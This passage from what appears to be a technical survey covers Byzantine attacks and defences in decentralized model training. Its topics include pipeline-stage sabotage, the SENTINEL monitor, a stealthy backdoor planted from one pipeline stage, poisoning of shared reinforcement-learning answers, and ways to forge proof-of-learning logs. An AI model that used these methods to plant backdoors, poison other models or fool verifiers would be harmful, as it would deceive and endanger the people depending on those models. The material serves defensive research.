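In a later volunteer run, Borzunov and colleagues chose a simpler way to keep attackers out. They and 37 volunteers trained a text-to-image model for two and a half months using Hivemind, an open-source library for training over the internet. Volunteers had to join an organization on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, so the researchers could authenticate them and measure their contributions. Borzunov and colleagues say a project could use robust aggregation, such as BTARD, instead of authentication or alongside it, but they describe only authentication in their own procedure and report no random audits. For a small group, a member list is much easier to run than BTARD, but someone trusted has to manage it, and it doesn't stop a registered member from sending false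 gradients.

*Protocol Learning, Decentralized Frontier Risk and the No-Off Problem* (2024) describes Hivemind as fault tolerant, but tolerating computers that disconnect is easier than tolerating ones that send false results. Pluralis, which builds software for multi-party training, also started from Hivemind and reused its distributed storage and other parts. Pluralis's training stack also draws on SWARM, a system for models too large for one volunteer's computer.

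Later systems that pay for computing power also use recomputation. Gensyn's *Verde* has suppliers store and hash intermediate versions of the model, and includes a library that makes different devices produce identical results. BTARD needs the same exact match between devices, but Verde's suppliers are paid strangers instead of volunteers.

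## When strangers hold different layers or supply the examples

BTARD's peers can check one another because each holds the whole model and computes a whole gradient. Many large models don't fit on one volunteer's computer, so some open projects give each participant only a few layers. Others use reinforcement learning, and their participants exchange written answers instead of gradients. In both cases, an attacker can do harm through messages that don't pass through a robust average of gradients.

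### One false message in a pipeline

Pipeline parallelism splits the model's layers into a chain of stages, and each participant holds one. In the forward pass, a stage processes its input and sends its output, known as activations, to the next stage. The last stage computes the loss. In the backward pass, each stage receives the gradient of the loss with respect to its output, uses it to update its layers, and sends the gradient with respect to its input to the previous stage.

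Suppose four participants each hold one stage of a model, and each stage multiplies its input by a single weight. The weights are 2, 3, 1 and 2, so an input of 1 becomes 2, 6, 6 and finally 12. If the correct output is 10 and the loss is ½(y − 10)², where y is the final output, the gradient for the first stage's weight is 12. If the second participant sends −6 instead of 6, the final output becomes −12 and the first stage's gradient becomes −132, which is 11 times too large and has the wrong sign. The gradients of the third and fourth stages are also 11 times too large. The other three participants are honest, yet the outputs of the last two look as abnormal as the attacker's.

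In *Exploring the Robustness of Decentralized Training for Large Language Models*, Lu, Yuan and colleagues (2023) explained why defences for whole gradients don't transfer to this setting. Projects with little hardware often run a single pipeline, so a stage has nothing to compare its input with. Activations also vary more with the data than gradients do, so their average is a poor guide to what any one of them should be.

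One study fine-tuned language models while an attacker controlled a random middle stage in a fixed share of the steps. The attacker reversed the sign of the activations or replaced the gradients with random noise. When the attacker sent noise in 70% of steps, perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text, rose at least sevenfold. At 30%, results were erratic, and some attacked models did better than the clean ones.

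### Repeating a neighbour's work

Lu and colleagues proposed that each stage also hold a copy of the previous stage's layers. Each stage receives the previous stage's input and output, repeats the computation and compares the results. An attacker could get past this check by computing correctly on an invented input, so each stage also sends its output directly to the stage two places later, which can then check that the input was genuine.

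A mismatch doesn't show which stage is at fault, because the stage reporting it may have sent a false report. A trusted central server that relays all the messages narrows the possible sources to two neighbouring stages. It then routes the data around both, and training continues without their layers for that step.

When the attack reversed activations in half of all steps, a model with 7 billion parameters ended with a perplexity of 818 on scientific abstracts. With the defence, it ended at 28, which is lower than the 59 it reached with neither attack nor defence. Lu and colleagues suspect that skipping layers reduced overfitting. The defence clearly prevents the collapse, but the comparison with normal training is hard to interpret because that training also went badly.

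The main disadvantage is that participants spend about half of their computing power repeating work. Random audits like BTARD's would take less computation, but some attacks on a pipeline ruin training within a few steps, possibly before an audit detects them.

### SENTINEL: a running average for every stage

*SENTINEL* (Dolatabadi, Ajanthan and colleagues at Pluralis, 2026) avoids repeating any work. It assumes that several workers hold copies of each stage and process different batches of text. Trusted machines called verifiers relay every message between stages.

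1. The verifier keeps a running average of the stage's activations, m(t) = β · m(t−1) + (1 − β) · a(t), where a(t) is the average over the workers in step t that it hasn't flagged. In the main tests β is 0.9.
2. It measures how far each worker's activations are from the previous running average. It uses four measures, including the average absolute difference and the share of entries with the opposite sign.
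3. It flags a worker if any of these distances is unusual compared with recent ones.
4. It bans a worker after five violations, or immediately if a distance is about 100 times over the limit. A worker can clear one violation with 100 clean steps in a row.

The verifiers check gradients in the same way, with β = 0.8.

The test for an unusual distance Γ uses the quartiles of recent distances, q1, q2 and q3:

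|Γ − q2| ≥ k · (q3 − q1)

If the quartiles are 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1 and k is 1.5, a worker passes with any distance between 0.7 and 1.3. A distance of zero fails, so at these settings a lazy worker couldn't pass by sending the running average. The verifier adjusts k to keep false alarms rare, for instance below 1%.

When a verifier flags a worker, it tells the later verifiers to disregard anomalies in the same batch, so that honest workers aren't blamed for an error that started earlier. The affected workers continue as usual, but in the backward pass they receive the running average of past gradients instead of the real ones. This keeps corrupt gradients out of their updates without revealing to the attacker that it was detected.

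The running average is essential. When Dolatabadi and colleagues compared workers only with their stage's average in the current step, 77% of the workers the system banned were honest, and training failed.

SENTINEL requires much of the trust that decentralized training tries to avoid. The project's coordinator runs the verifiers, and the workers handling the first and last stages must be honest because they process the data and the loss. All workers must be honest during the first 1,000 steps, while the verifiers establish a baseline for normal behavior. The coordinator doesn't need expensive hardware, though. Dolatabadi and colleagues estimate that renting a verifier costs about $0.15 per hour, compared with $1.21 for a GPU worker.

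### What SENTINEL caught

In the main tests, 128 workers, eight at each of 16 stages, trained a language model with 0.6 billion parameters. At each stage open to attack, two of the eight workers were attackers, and only a quarter of the attackers were active at a time. The table shows the loss on held-out text after 5,000 steps, which was 3.82 without an attack. The F1 score combines the share of attackers that SENTINEL banned with the share of banned workers that were attackers.

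| What the attackers sent | Loss without SENTINEL | Loss with SENTINEL | F1 score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activations: all zeros | 11.76 | 3.81 | 100% |
| Activations: reversed sign | 4.11 | 3.82 | 100% |
| Activations: values from 100 steps earlier | 7.68 | 3.84 | 94% |
| Activations: subtle noise modelled on ALIE | 7.68 | 3.83 | 100% |
| Gradients: values from 100 steps earlier | 10.16 | 3.83 | 100% |
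| Gradients: subtle noise modelled on ALIE | 4.18 | 3.94 | 88% |
| Gradients: reversed sign | 3.89 | 3.89 | 0% |
| Gradients: 1% of signs reversed at random | 3.98 | 3.99 | 0% |

SENTINEL stopped every attack that would have wrecked training, but it detected none of the attackers that reversed the signs of gradients. This is probably because a gradient's entries are positive in some batches and negative in others, so their running average is close to zero. If the average is 0 and the true value is 0.5, the false value of −0.5 is just as far from the average.

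Undetected attackers raised the loss from 3.82 to 3.99, which is about 19% higher perplexity. Dolatabadi and colleagues call this effect negligible, and it is small next to the damage from other attacks, but it is far larger than chance variation. When they repeated two other tests with five random seeds each, the loss varied by less than 0.01. Undetected attackers are also never removed, and these tests had few attackers active at once.

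They support their view with a theorem whose bound on the remaining error grows with the detection threshold. The proof shows that every change below a certain size passes the test, but then wrongly treats that size as the largest change that can pass. For example, reversing a gradient changes it by twice its length, yet the result still passes. The bound also multiplies an error by a separate factor for each later stage. If every stage could double an error, one introduced at stage 2 of 16 could grow more than 16,000-fold.

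SENTINEL had mixed results in harder tests. When three of the eight workers per stage used various attacks, it banned 92% of the attackers, and the loss was only 0.01 higher than normal. However, about one in six of the workers it banned was honest. In the largest model, with 4 billion parameters and 176 workers, it found 69% of the attackers, and the loss was 3.71 instead of 3.67. In a model with 1.2 billion parameters, five of every eight workers it banned for sending old activations were honest.

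Dolatabadi and colleagues also tried an attacker that knows the method, keeps its own running average and drifts slowly towards a target. SENTINEL caught all of these attackers. They didn't try an attacker that deliberately exploits the weakness against reversed gradients. In another test, SENTINEL protected a 128-worker run from attacks that disrupted undefended training. That run used SWARM on rented cloud machines, not on volunteers' computers.

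### What robust averaging can still protect

Workers that hold the same stage average their parameter gradients, and the older defences still apply to this step. Dolatabadi and colleagues replaced the average with Krum or Bulyan and found that training still worked under mixed attacks. None of the attackers targeted the averaging itself, so this shows only that the two kinds of defence are compatible.

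The guarantees of these rules don't carry over so easily, because they require most of the inputs to come from workers whose gradients are correct, and an honest worker that receives false activations computes a false gradient. Suppose that active attackers make up a quarter of the workers at each of 14 middle stages, and that each batch takes a random route through the stages. Without verifiers, only about 2% of batches would reach the last stage without passing through an attacker. For most batches to avoid attackers, fewer than 5% of the workers at each stage could be attackers.

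Verifiers solve this problem if they catch false activations where they first appear, but they also need an honest majority at every stage. The tests ensured this by fixing the number of attackers per stage. If a coordinator instead assigned 128 workers, 32 of them attackers, at random to 16 stages of eight, then on average attackers would make up at least half of the workers in one or two stages. Dolatabadi and colleagues give a formula for how many workers each stage needs to make this unlikely. With a quarter of the workers malicious and 16 stages, the formula gives 60 workers per stage for a 99% guarantee.

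### A backdoor from a single stage

An attacker that wants the training run to succeed is harder to detect. Ersoy, Blagoev and colleagues (2026) showed in *Backdoor Attacks on Decentralised Post-Training* that the holder of one middle stage of the pipeline can plant a backdoor with a secret trigger. The lead researchers, who work at Gensyn, describe this as the first backdoor attack on pipeline parallelism.

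The attacker doesn't see the training text or the model's answers. Before training, it uses a public copy of the original model to work out how its own layers would have to change. During training, it makes this change in small steps while otherwise doing its job.

Ersoy and colleagues split a language model with about 1 billion parameters into four stages and fine-tuned it on financial conversations. The attacker held the second stage. Without an attack, the fine-tuned model complied with about 20% of unsafe requests. With the attack, it complied with 94% of unsafe requests that contained the attacker's trigger. The loss on financial text hardly changed, so the other participants would have had no reason to suspect an attack.

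After further safety training, the backdoor still worked on more than 60% of unsafe prompts. Safety training did erase it when the attacker made the whole change at the start instead of gradually. The gradual version was also harder to notice.

The experiment covers one small model, and Ersoy and colleagues tested no defence during training. SENTINEL might well miss the attack, because its running average adapts to gradual change and it was designed to catch attacks that disrupt training. A neighbour that keeps and independently updates its own copy of the attacker's layers should detect that the two copies no longer match. Robust averaging could help if several workers held the stage and compared their parameters, but in this experiment only the attacker held it.

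### Learning from other people's answers

Reinforcement learning improves a language model by rewarding its better answers. In a popular method called GRPO, the model writes a group of answers to each prompt, and a simple program rewards those with the right format and final result. The method then compares each reward r with the group's mean μ and standard deviation σ:

advantage = (r − μ) / σ

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. If three of twelve answers earn a reward of 1 and the rest earn 0, the correct answers have an advantage of about 1.7 and the others about −0.6.

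This work is easy to divide among strangers because they only need to exchange text. Each node writes some answers, collects everyone else's, scores them all itself and updates its own model, so no node has to accept a gradient from anyone. But Blagoev, Ersoy and Chen (2025) showed in *Hail to the Thief* that attackers can influence the other nodes' models through the answers they share.

The method applies one advantage to every word of an answer, so if an attacker inserts an unrelated sentence into a correct solution, the solution still earns the full reward and honest models learn the sentence along with the arithmetic.

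Blagoev and colleagues tested this with four nodes, one of them malicious, and models with 1.5 billion parameters. They ran each attack five times.

| What the attacker's answers contained | Effect on honest models within 100 training steps |
|---|---|
| An irrelevant phrase | Appeared in almost all answers after about 40 steps |
| The claim that 2 and 2 make 5 | Appeared in about 90% of relevant cases |
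| Code that loads the attacker's software library | Appeared in more than half of solutions |
| Correct but needlessly long reasoning | Answers more than doubled in length |

Poisoned answers can strongly influence an update even when they are a minority of the group. If a share k of the group's answers are poisoned and only those earn a reward, each has an advantage of √((1 − k)/k), so their combined weight in the update is √(k(1 − k)). This weight is largest when half of the answers are poisoned, and at a fifth it is still 80% of the maximum. If every answer in the group is correct, the standard deviation of the rewards, σ, is zero and nobody learns from the group.

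Attackers gain the most when each node chooses its own prompts and writes all the answers to them, because one attacker then controls every answer in a group. In that setting, the false-sum attack was only slightly less effective when the attacker held a smaller share of the nodes. When all nodes answer the same prompts, honest answers compete with the attacker's in each group, and attacks fail if the attacker's share is very low.

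Hiding the correct answers from the nodes doesn't help much either, because the attackers can generate several solutions and assume the most common result is correct.

### Filtering answers

Krum and similar rules look for outliers, but when strangers supply the examples, outliers are often the most useful contributions. Early in training, a model may find only one correct solution in a dozen attempts, and it improves by learning from that one. A filter that removes answers with unusual rewards would remove that solution. Median-based rules are also hard to apply because there is no obvious way to take the median of several pieces of text.

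If all nodes hold the same model, they can check whether it could plausibly have written each answer. In the version Blagoev and colleagues tested, every word or word fragment had to be among the model's 50 most likely choices at that point. This stopped the irrelevant phrase and the malicious code. It didn't stop the false sum, presumably because "5" is among the 50 most likely continuations of "2 + 2 =". It also didn't stop the long answers, since the model had written those itself.

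Nodes with different models can use a separate language model as a judge and give no reward to answers it classifies as malicious. A judge with 14 billion parameters also stopped the phrase and the code. The false sum spread for about 50 steps before the honest models unlearned it. The judge again failed to block long answers, so Blagoev and colleagues suggest a length limit suited to each task.

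The judge accepts some poisoned answers and rejects some honest ones. When it reasoned step by step, it accepted fewer than 4% of answers with the irrelevant phrase but rejected about a quarter of good honest answers. Without this reasoning, it accepted 95% of the honest answers and 86% of the poisoned ones. A larger judge wasn't consistently better. One with 32 billion parameters accepted 37% of the answers with the phrase. None of the attackers tried to fool the judge, for example by adding instructions addressed to it.

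Recomputation carries over better than outlier detection. If all nodes have the same model, their hardware gives identical results and the random seed is public, any node can regenerate an answer and reject it if a single word differs. Blagoev and colleagues suggest this but didn't test it. The group would also have to assign the seeds, as BTARD assigns batches. The attacker in the long-answer test generated 80 answers to each question and submitted the longest of those with the highest reward. If it could pick its own seed, it could still do this and pass the check.

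## Proof-of-learning: showing that the training was really done

BTARD's validators recompute single gradients during training. But a worker may also train alone for thousands of steps and return only the finished model. *Proof-of-Learning* (Jia, Yaghini and colleagues, 2021) proposed that the worker keep a log from which a verifier can replay parts of the run. A project could use the log to check the work of untrusted machines, and the owner of a stolen model could use it to prove that they had trained the model first.

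### Logging and replaying

The method works as follows.

1. The trainer saves its starting weights, and saves the weights again every k steps. Each saved copy is a checkpoint.
2. For every step, it records which examples it used, a signature of those examples, and settings such as the step size.
3. It encrypts the log for the verifier, signs it and publishes it with a timestamp, so nobody can copy it and claim to have been first.
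4. The verifier tests whether the starting weights look like random draws from the claimed distribution. If training began from an existing model, that model needs its own proof.
5. The verifier picks some of the segments between checkpoints. For each one, it loads the first checkpoint, repeats the k steps on the logged examples and compares the result with the next checkpoint.
6. It accepts the segment if the distance between the two sets of weights is at most a tolerance δ.

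Jia and colleagues tested this on two image classifiers, each trained for 200 passes through the data with 390 steps per pass, or 78,000 steps. If a segment has 12 steps and the verifier replays one segment per pass, it repeats 2,400 steps, about 3% of the work. The log then contains 6,500 checkpoints, which would take up 13 terabytes for a model with a billion parameters at two bytes each. Saving one checkpoint per pass would reduce this to 400 gigabytes, but the verifier would then have to repeat the whole run to replay one segment per pass.

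### Why the replay never matches exactly

Computers round numbers, so the order of a sum can change its result. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, 100,000,000 + 1 − 100,000,000 gives 0, because the 1 is lost in rounding, while 100,000,000 − 100,000,000 + 1 gives 1. The order may change between runs on a single GPU, and it varies between GPUs, which is also a problem for BTARD's hash checks. Each small difference changes the next gradient, so the differences grow.

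Jia and colleagues replayed a whole run on CIFAR-10 with the same starting weights and the same order of examples. The result was 96% as far from the original as an independently trained model would be. When they replayed one step at a time, the error was 0.1% of that distance. Software settings that force a fixed order of operations cut the full-run error to 57% for the smaller network, but slowed training and lowered accuracy by more than one percentage point. They didn't help with the larger network.

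The verifier therefore has to replay short segments and set δ above the noise but far below the distance between unrelated models. If δ is 1% of that distance, a dishonest worker can shift every checkpoint by almost 1% and still pass. About a hundred such shifts in the same direction would add up to the full distance, unless later training undid them. ALIE exploits the spread of honest gradients in a similar way.

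### Random checks and largest updates

If a tenth of the segments are false and the verifier replays 20 at random, it catches at least one with probability

1 − 0.9²⁰ ≈ 88%

With 44 checks, the probability rises to 99%. But if only one segment in a thousand is false, 20 checks catch it 2% of the time.

A thief may need to fake only one segment of the training. For example, the thief can train a new model briefly from a random start, jump to the stolen weights and then train a little more. In the setup of Jia and colleagues, a random sample of 200 steps would have only a 1 in 390 chance of including the jump. They therefore recommend replaying the largest updates in each pass. This rule always finds the jump, because it was about as long as the distance between unrelated models and far longer than any honest update.

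Under this rule, a forger also knows which updates the verifier will check, so only the largest updates in the log have to be genuine. Jia and colleagues noticed this weakness and suggested adding random checks and testing the accuracy of the checkpoints. Fang, Jia and colleagues later built such a forgery in *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (2022). It contained five large, genuine updates in every pass, so a verifier that checked the five largest always picked those.

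With segments of ten steps, the forger would have to train honestly for only 50 of the 390 steps in each pass. Including the filler between them, producing the log would take about a sixth as much computation as honest training. A verifier that drew five of the 39 segments at random would have less than a 1 in 500,000 chance of drawing only the genuine ones in a given pass. But random checks help only if the filler fails when replayed, and it may not fail if the tolerance is fixed.

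### Forging a whole log

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *"Adversarial Examples" for Proof-of-Learning*, showed that a forger can use the tolerance to invent a training history. The forger has the finished model, its settings and a dataset it can alter, but not the original checkpoints or the order of the examples. It creates checkpoints that each differ from the next by less than δ. It then alters the training images, too slightly for a person to see, so that training on them hardly moves the model. The replay therefore ends near the checkpoint where it began, which is also near the next one.

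By their count, one forged step takes as much work as 31 honest ones, but the forged log can be much shorter. On CIFAR-10, a forged log of just over 1,000 steps passed verification and took about 40% of the work of honest training. On the harder CIFAR-100, the forgery both passed and saved time only with a log of 1,300 to 1,700 steps. The forgery also worked when the forger and the honest trainer had separate halves of the data, so a verifier couldn't expose it by comparing their datasets.

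Zhang and colleagues suggest a tolerance that shrinks as training stabilizes, but concede that a forger could respond by placing later checkpoints closer together. They also suggest a cryptographic proof of the whole computation, which would be secure but far too slow.

Fang and colleagues, who include all the researchers behind the original proposal, object that this forgery depends on generous settings. On CIFAR-100, Zhang and colleagues used segments of 100 steps and a tolerance of 10%, but the verifier chooses these numbers. When Fang and colleagues made both about ten times smaller, the forgery failed.

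They then found a simpler forgery that defeats any fixed tolerance. The trainer reports its own step sizes, and if these are tiny, the replay barely changes the model, whatever the data are. The forger doesn't need to alter any images or even have the original dataset. The forged log passed even when the verifier replayed every segment, so more checks would not have helped. Forging a segment takes about as much computation as running the model forward once, whereas 100 honest steps take about 300 times as much.

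### A tolerance that depends on the update

Fang and colleagues' remedy is to compare the error with the size of the update. Let g be the change in the weights according to the log and g′ the change in the replay. The verifier accepts the segment only if

‖g − g′‖ < α · min(‖g‖, ‖g′‖)

Suppose the fixed tolerance and α are both 1. An honest update of length 10 whose replay differs from it by 0.5 passes both tests. A forged update of length 0.5 whose replay moves the model by 0.01 passes the fixed test, because the two differ by at most 0.51. It fails the new test, which allows a difference of less than 0.01.

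With α = 1, this rule stopped every forgery known at the time. Nobody has proved that it will stop others, because there is no precise model of how hardware noise affects training. The rule is also better suited to catching someone who claims training they didn't do than someone who sabotages the model. A worker that does the training but wants to damage the model can still shift a checkpoint by almost the full length of the honest update.

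A project that hires workers can also defend itself by choosing the order of the examples and the step sizes for them. The forgeries that fill a whole log work only if the forger can set one or the other.

It is harder to tell whether someone who has the final weights could find a genuine sequence of training steps that leads to them, using less computation than training does. No tolerance would expose such a forgery, since every step would be real. Fang and colleagues' tests suggest that this is difficult. The weight vectors of networks trained with different random choices ended up about 71 apart, although their length was only about 55. When the researchers took a new model and tried a step on each training example in turn, none of the steps brought it closer to the target weights. They believe no method for finding such a sequence exists yet but can't prove it. *Open Problems in Technical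 AI Governance* (2024) still lists proof-of-learning that resists forgery as a task for future research.

### Honest work on bad data

A valid log is evidence that a worker ran certain steps on certain data, but not that the data were clean. A worker that flips the labels of its examples and then trains on them as instructed passes every replay, however strict the tolerance. The signatures in the log only prevent it from swapping the examples later. BTARD avoids this problem only because its peers share a public dataset.

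*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) therefore sets a stricter goal, called proof of training data. The verifier should be able to tell which dataset produced a model, so it can inspect that dataset for harmful material. The forger may now spend more than honest training would cost, because it wants to hide data and doesn't need to save money.

The trainer gives the verifier its data, code, settings and checkpoints. Before training, it also commits to a random seed that determines the starting weights and the order of the examples, so it can't choose either to suit a forgery. The verifier then looks for signs that the model has memorized the examples it supposedly trained on. For an example d and weights W, the measure of memorization is

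M(d, W) = average loss on unseen examples − loss on d

Suppose the average loss on unseen text is 3.0. Before a training segment, the loss on one of its examples is also 3.0, so M is 0. If that loss falls to 2.8 just after the segment, M rises to 0.2. Choi and colleagues found that memorization peaks at the checkpoint right after the model sees an example and then fades. The pattern appeared in GPT-2 and the Pythia language models, and was clearer at 1 billion parameters than at 70 million.

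The same measure gives an upper limit on how much of a segment the trainer skipped. Skipped examples are unseen, so about a tenth of them should have a rise in M as small as the lowest tenth of unseen examples. If only 3% of the segment's examples have a rise that small, the trainer can have skipped at most about 3/10 of the segment. The verifier can estimate this limit from a small sample without replaying any training.

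These checks can add as little as 1.3% to the training computation, and they caught all the known attacks on proof-of-learning. But Choi and colleagues call them heuristic and expect any efficient check to miss a forgery that changes only a few examples. A poisoner who needs only a few examples could therefore leave them out of the reported dataset. If the poisoner reports them, the verifier still has to recognize them as harmful.

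The checks also give the verifier access to private data. Ordinary proof-of-learning has this drawback too, even if the trainer reveals only the examples needed for each replay. If the verifier replayed one 12-step segment per pass, it would see 99.8% of the dataset after 200 passes, according to the formula of Jia and colleagues.

### Removing the noise

*Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* aims to make every machine produce identical numbers, so that the verifier can set the tolerance to zero. A checkpoint that differed from its replay by a single rounding error would then fail, and neither the altered images nor the tiny step sizes would help a forger.

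Exact replay would also shrink the published log. Jia and colleagues considered storing hashes of the checkpoints but rejected the idea because rounding errors would change the hashes. Without those errors, a hash of a few dozen bytes could replace gigabytes of weights, although the trainer would still have to supply the first checkpoint of any segment the verifier wanted to replay.

Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026) point out in *zkLLMPoT* that a third party still needs the data and enough computing power to repeat the training. If it repeats only a sample of segments, it can still miss a false one.

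### Proofs without a replay

A zero-knowledge proof lets a trainer show that it carried out a computation correctly without revealing the private inputs. The verifier checks a short proof instead of repeating the work, so it needs no tolerance and no sampling. The trainer has to do more work, because it must turn the computation into a very large system of equations.

*Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) explains that training is much harder to prove than a single use of a model, because it is long and often random, and each step depends on the one before. Liang and colleagues report that the early practical systems handled little more than logistic regression. Kaizen, a 2024 system for deep networks, takes about 15 minutes to prove each training step of the image classifier VGG-11. At that rate, proving 78,000 steps one after another would take more than two years. *ZKBoost* (2026) applies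 such proofs to XGBoost, which builds decision trees instead of neural networks.

A system called ZkAudit also addresses the data. The trainer commits to a dataset and a model, and proves that training on that dataset produced the model. An auditor can then request a calculation on the hidden data and get the result with a proof that it is correct. The auditor could find a property they think to ask about, but can't browse the examples for anything suspicious.

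Liang and colleagues reduce the computation needed by proving much less. The auditor chooses a test, such as the average loss on some text, and a range of acceptable scores. The auditor reveals the text only after the trainer commits to its weights, so the trainer can't tune the model to it. The trainer then proves what score the committed weights achieve. The computation needed for this proof doesn't depend on how long training took.

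For models with 1.1–1.5 billion parameters, generating the proof took 41–59 seconds on texts of 512 tokens (words or word fragments). For 13 billion parameters it took 131 seconds, and checking the proof took less than half a second. These times come from benchmarks of individual operations and include only those operations, so a complete proof may take longer. The proof also applies to a copy of the model with its weights rounded to integers.

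Despite its name, zkLLMPoT doesn't prove that any training took place. A thief could pass the check by committing to a stolen model. A worker whose model contains a backdoor could also pass, unless the auditor's text happened to include the trigger.

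## Paying strangers to train: scores, spot checks and stakes

A volunteer gains little by faking training, but a paid worker that does so keeps the money and saves the cost of computing. Projects that pay strangers therefore have to deal with peers that want the most money for the least work, as well as attackers that want to damage the model.

Economists call the first kind of misbehaviour free-riding. Pluralis gives the example of a worker that sends random gradients because they take less computation to produce than correct ones. A worker can also copy another peer's update, or register under two names and send the same update twice. Random gradients may look like outliers, but a copy is exactly as close to the median as the original, so a robust aggregation rule has no basis for rejecting it.

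In a public run, Pluralis trained a model with 7.5 billion parameters on more than 1,700 consumer GPUs. It checked the integrity of participants' code to keep out cheats, and describes this check as a weak form of verification.

### When cheating loses money

A project can check a few results at random, as BTARD does, and make cheats forfeit a deposit, called a stake. Let p be the probability of catching a cheat, g the profit from a fake result that goes undetected, and s the stake. A fake result earns (1 − p)g − ps on average, so cheating loses money if

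ps > (1 − p)g

| Probability of detection | The stake must exceed |
|---|---|
| 50% | the gain |
| 10% | 9 times the gain |
| 5% | 19 times the gain |
| 1% | 99 times the gain |

The same stake is enough against a worker that cheats on every task until it gets caught. At p = 5%, such a worker gets away with 19 fakes on average before it loses the stake. But p also depends on how many fakes the check misses. If the project checks 5% of results and the check misses half of all fakes, p is only 2.5% and the stake must exceed 39 times the gain.

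Large stakes make false alarms expensive for honest workers. Suppose a task pays $1, faking a result costs nothing, and the project checks one result in 20. The stake must then be at least $19 to keep faking from being profitable. An honest worker that spends 80 cents on computing earns 20 cents per task. If the check wrongly rejects a tenth of the honest results it examines, this worker loses its stake and its pay, $20 in total, once in every 200 tasks on average. This loss averages 10 cents per task, or half the worker's profit.

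Stakes are much less effective against a saboteur, who also gains whatever the damage is worth to them. If a competitor values a hidden backdoor at $100,000, the stake would have to exceed $1.9 million to deter it, and the project cannot know how much the competitor values the backdoor. A saboteur may also need to succeed only once, and at p = 5% the first attempt has a 95% chance of going undetected.

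The condition also covers only what the check counts as cheating. The poisoned answers that Blagoev and colleagues studied earned the full reward, so a project that based payment on reward would pay the attackers who submitted them.

### Gauntlet: paying for a lower loss

BTARD's exact recomputation doesn't suit a project that wants paid workers to compete, because a worker may find better settings or process more data than the project asked for. *Incentivizing Permissionless Distributed Learning of LLMs* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2025) instead proposes scoring each update by its effect on the model. Its system, Gauntlet, runs on Bittensor, which *Bittensor Protocol* (2025) describes as a blockchain network that rewards participants for contributing machine learning models and evaluating those of others.

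Each round works as follows.

1. The system assigns each peer its own portion of the data. The peer trains on it, and on more data if it wishes, and uploads its update Δ before a deadline.
2. A validator picks a few peers at random. For each one, it applies a scaled-down version of the update to the current model θ and measures how far the loss L falls on a random sample D:

   LossScore = L(θ, D) − L(θ − βΔ, D)

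3. It repeats the measurement on the peer's assigned data, and keeps a running average μ of how often the update helps more there than on random data. Each round counts as +1 or −1.
4. It ranks the peers it has tested by LossScore and updates their ratings with OpenSkill, a rating system for multiplayer games. The raw scores vary too much from round to round to compare directly.
5. It multiplies each peer's rating by μ. The peers with the highest results contribute to the next model, all with equal weight.

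The third step defends against copying. Suppose A's update lowers the loss by 0.006 on A's assigned data and by 0.004 on other text. If B submits a copy, the update wasn't trained on B's assigned data, so it lowers the loss by about 0.004 both there and on other text. B gets +1 about as often as −1, so its μ and final score stay near zero.

A second set of checks needs less compute and covers more peers. The validator looks for late, missing or badly formatted updates, and compares a few of each peer's parameters with its own to estimate how many updates the peer has fallen behind. Each failure multiplies μ by 0.75, so five in a row reduce it to less than a quarter of its earlier value.

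Gauntlet subtracts the lowest score from every peer's score, squares the results and pays peers in proportion. Peers with scores of 2, 3 and 5 would get 0%, 10% and 90% of the reward. Lidin and colleagues want this to encourage a user with ten GPUs to run one strong peer instead of ten weak ones. Ignoring the subtraction, the strong peer earns more than the ten weak ones combined only if its score is more than √10, or about 3.2, times a weak peer's.

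### What Gauntlet can miss

In its first large run, Templar, the project behind Gauntlet, trained a model with 1.2 billion parameters for 20,000 rounds, and anyone could join. The model used the updates of the top 15 peers, but validators could run the main test on only five peers per round. With random selection, they could therefore test any given peer this way in at most one round in three.

Lidin and colleagues acknowledge that a peer could cause harm undetected, or send one very damaging update before its score falls. To limit this, they scale all updates to the same length and use only the sign of each entry in the total. They report that the scaling greatly reduced the effect of Byzantine peers, but give no figures. Their controlled simulation compared three peers, none of them an attacker: an ordinary peer, one that processed twice as much data, and one that had fallen three rounds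 behind. The ratings separated all three.

The paper describes stakes for validators, but a peer that cheats mainly loses its rating and future rewards. Those future rewards replace the stake s in the deterrence condition, and they are worth little to a peer that plans to leave soon.

On three standard tests, the finished model scored about the same as a conventionally trained model given the same number of steps. It learned faster in the first half of the run, which Lidin and colleagues take as a sign that peers processed extra data or tuned their settings to earn more.

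Gauntlet also depends on all peers and validators holding the same model. In an earlier version, their models could drift apart somewhat, and validators then couldn't tell whether a poor score came from a bad update or from a difference between the models. This kind of scoring would be hard to combine with gossip, where each node has its own version of the model.

### Covenant-72B

The same team, now at Covenant AI, used Gauntlet for a much larger run. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) reports training a 72-billion-parameter model on about 1.1 trillion tokens, again with open participation. Each peer needed at least eight NVIDIA B200 GPUs, far more hardware than a typical volunteer project requires.

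Each peer trained alone for 20 minutes, compressed the change in its weights by a factor of more than 146, and uploaded it. Communication then took about 70 seconds, so the GPUs were busy 94.5% of the time. The system scaled each update relative to the median update length before averaging, so that no single peer could dominate the average.

At least 70 different peers took part over the run. On average, 24.4 peers submitted an update each round, and 16.9 of these updates were used, with a limit of 20 per round. Lidin and colleagues say that Gauntlet filtered out updates that looked poor or dishonest, including suspected copies, but they don't break down the exclusions. The 7.5 updates left out per round may have come from saboteurs, free-riders, honest peers that the filter misjudged, or good peers that didn't fit under the limit, so the run gives no estimate of Gauntlet's false-alarm rate.

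On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, the model scored 67.1%, compared with 65.6% for Meta's Llama 2 70B, a 2023 model trained on nearly twice as many tokens. On HellaSwag, which tests common sense, it scored 80.6%, compared with Llama's 84.3%. Covenant AI has published the model's checkpoints, so outsiders can repeat these tests, but they can't tell from the checkpoints what the filter rejected.

These scores show that misbehaviour didn't ruin the model, but they are weak evidence against hidden damage, because Gauntlet mainly measures the loss on ordinary text, which a backdoor like that of Ersoy and colleagues hardly changes. The run was also small by the standards of leading laboratories. According to BTC-ECHO's *Anthropic-Gründer horcht auf*, the research group Epoch AI estimated shortly before the Covenant-72B report that decentralized runs were about 1,000 times smaller than frontier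 models.

### Who controls the payments

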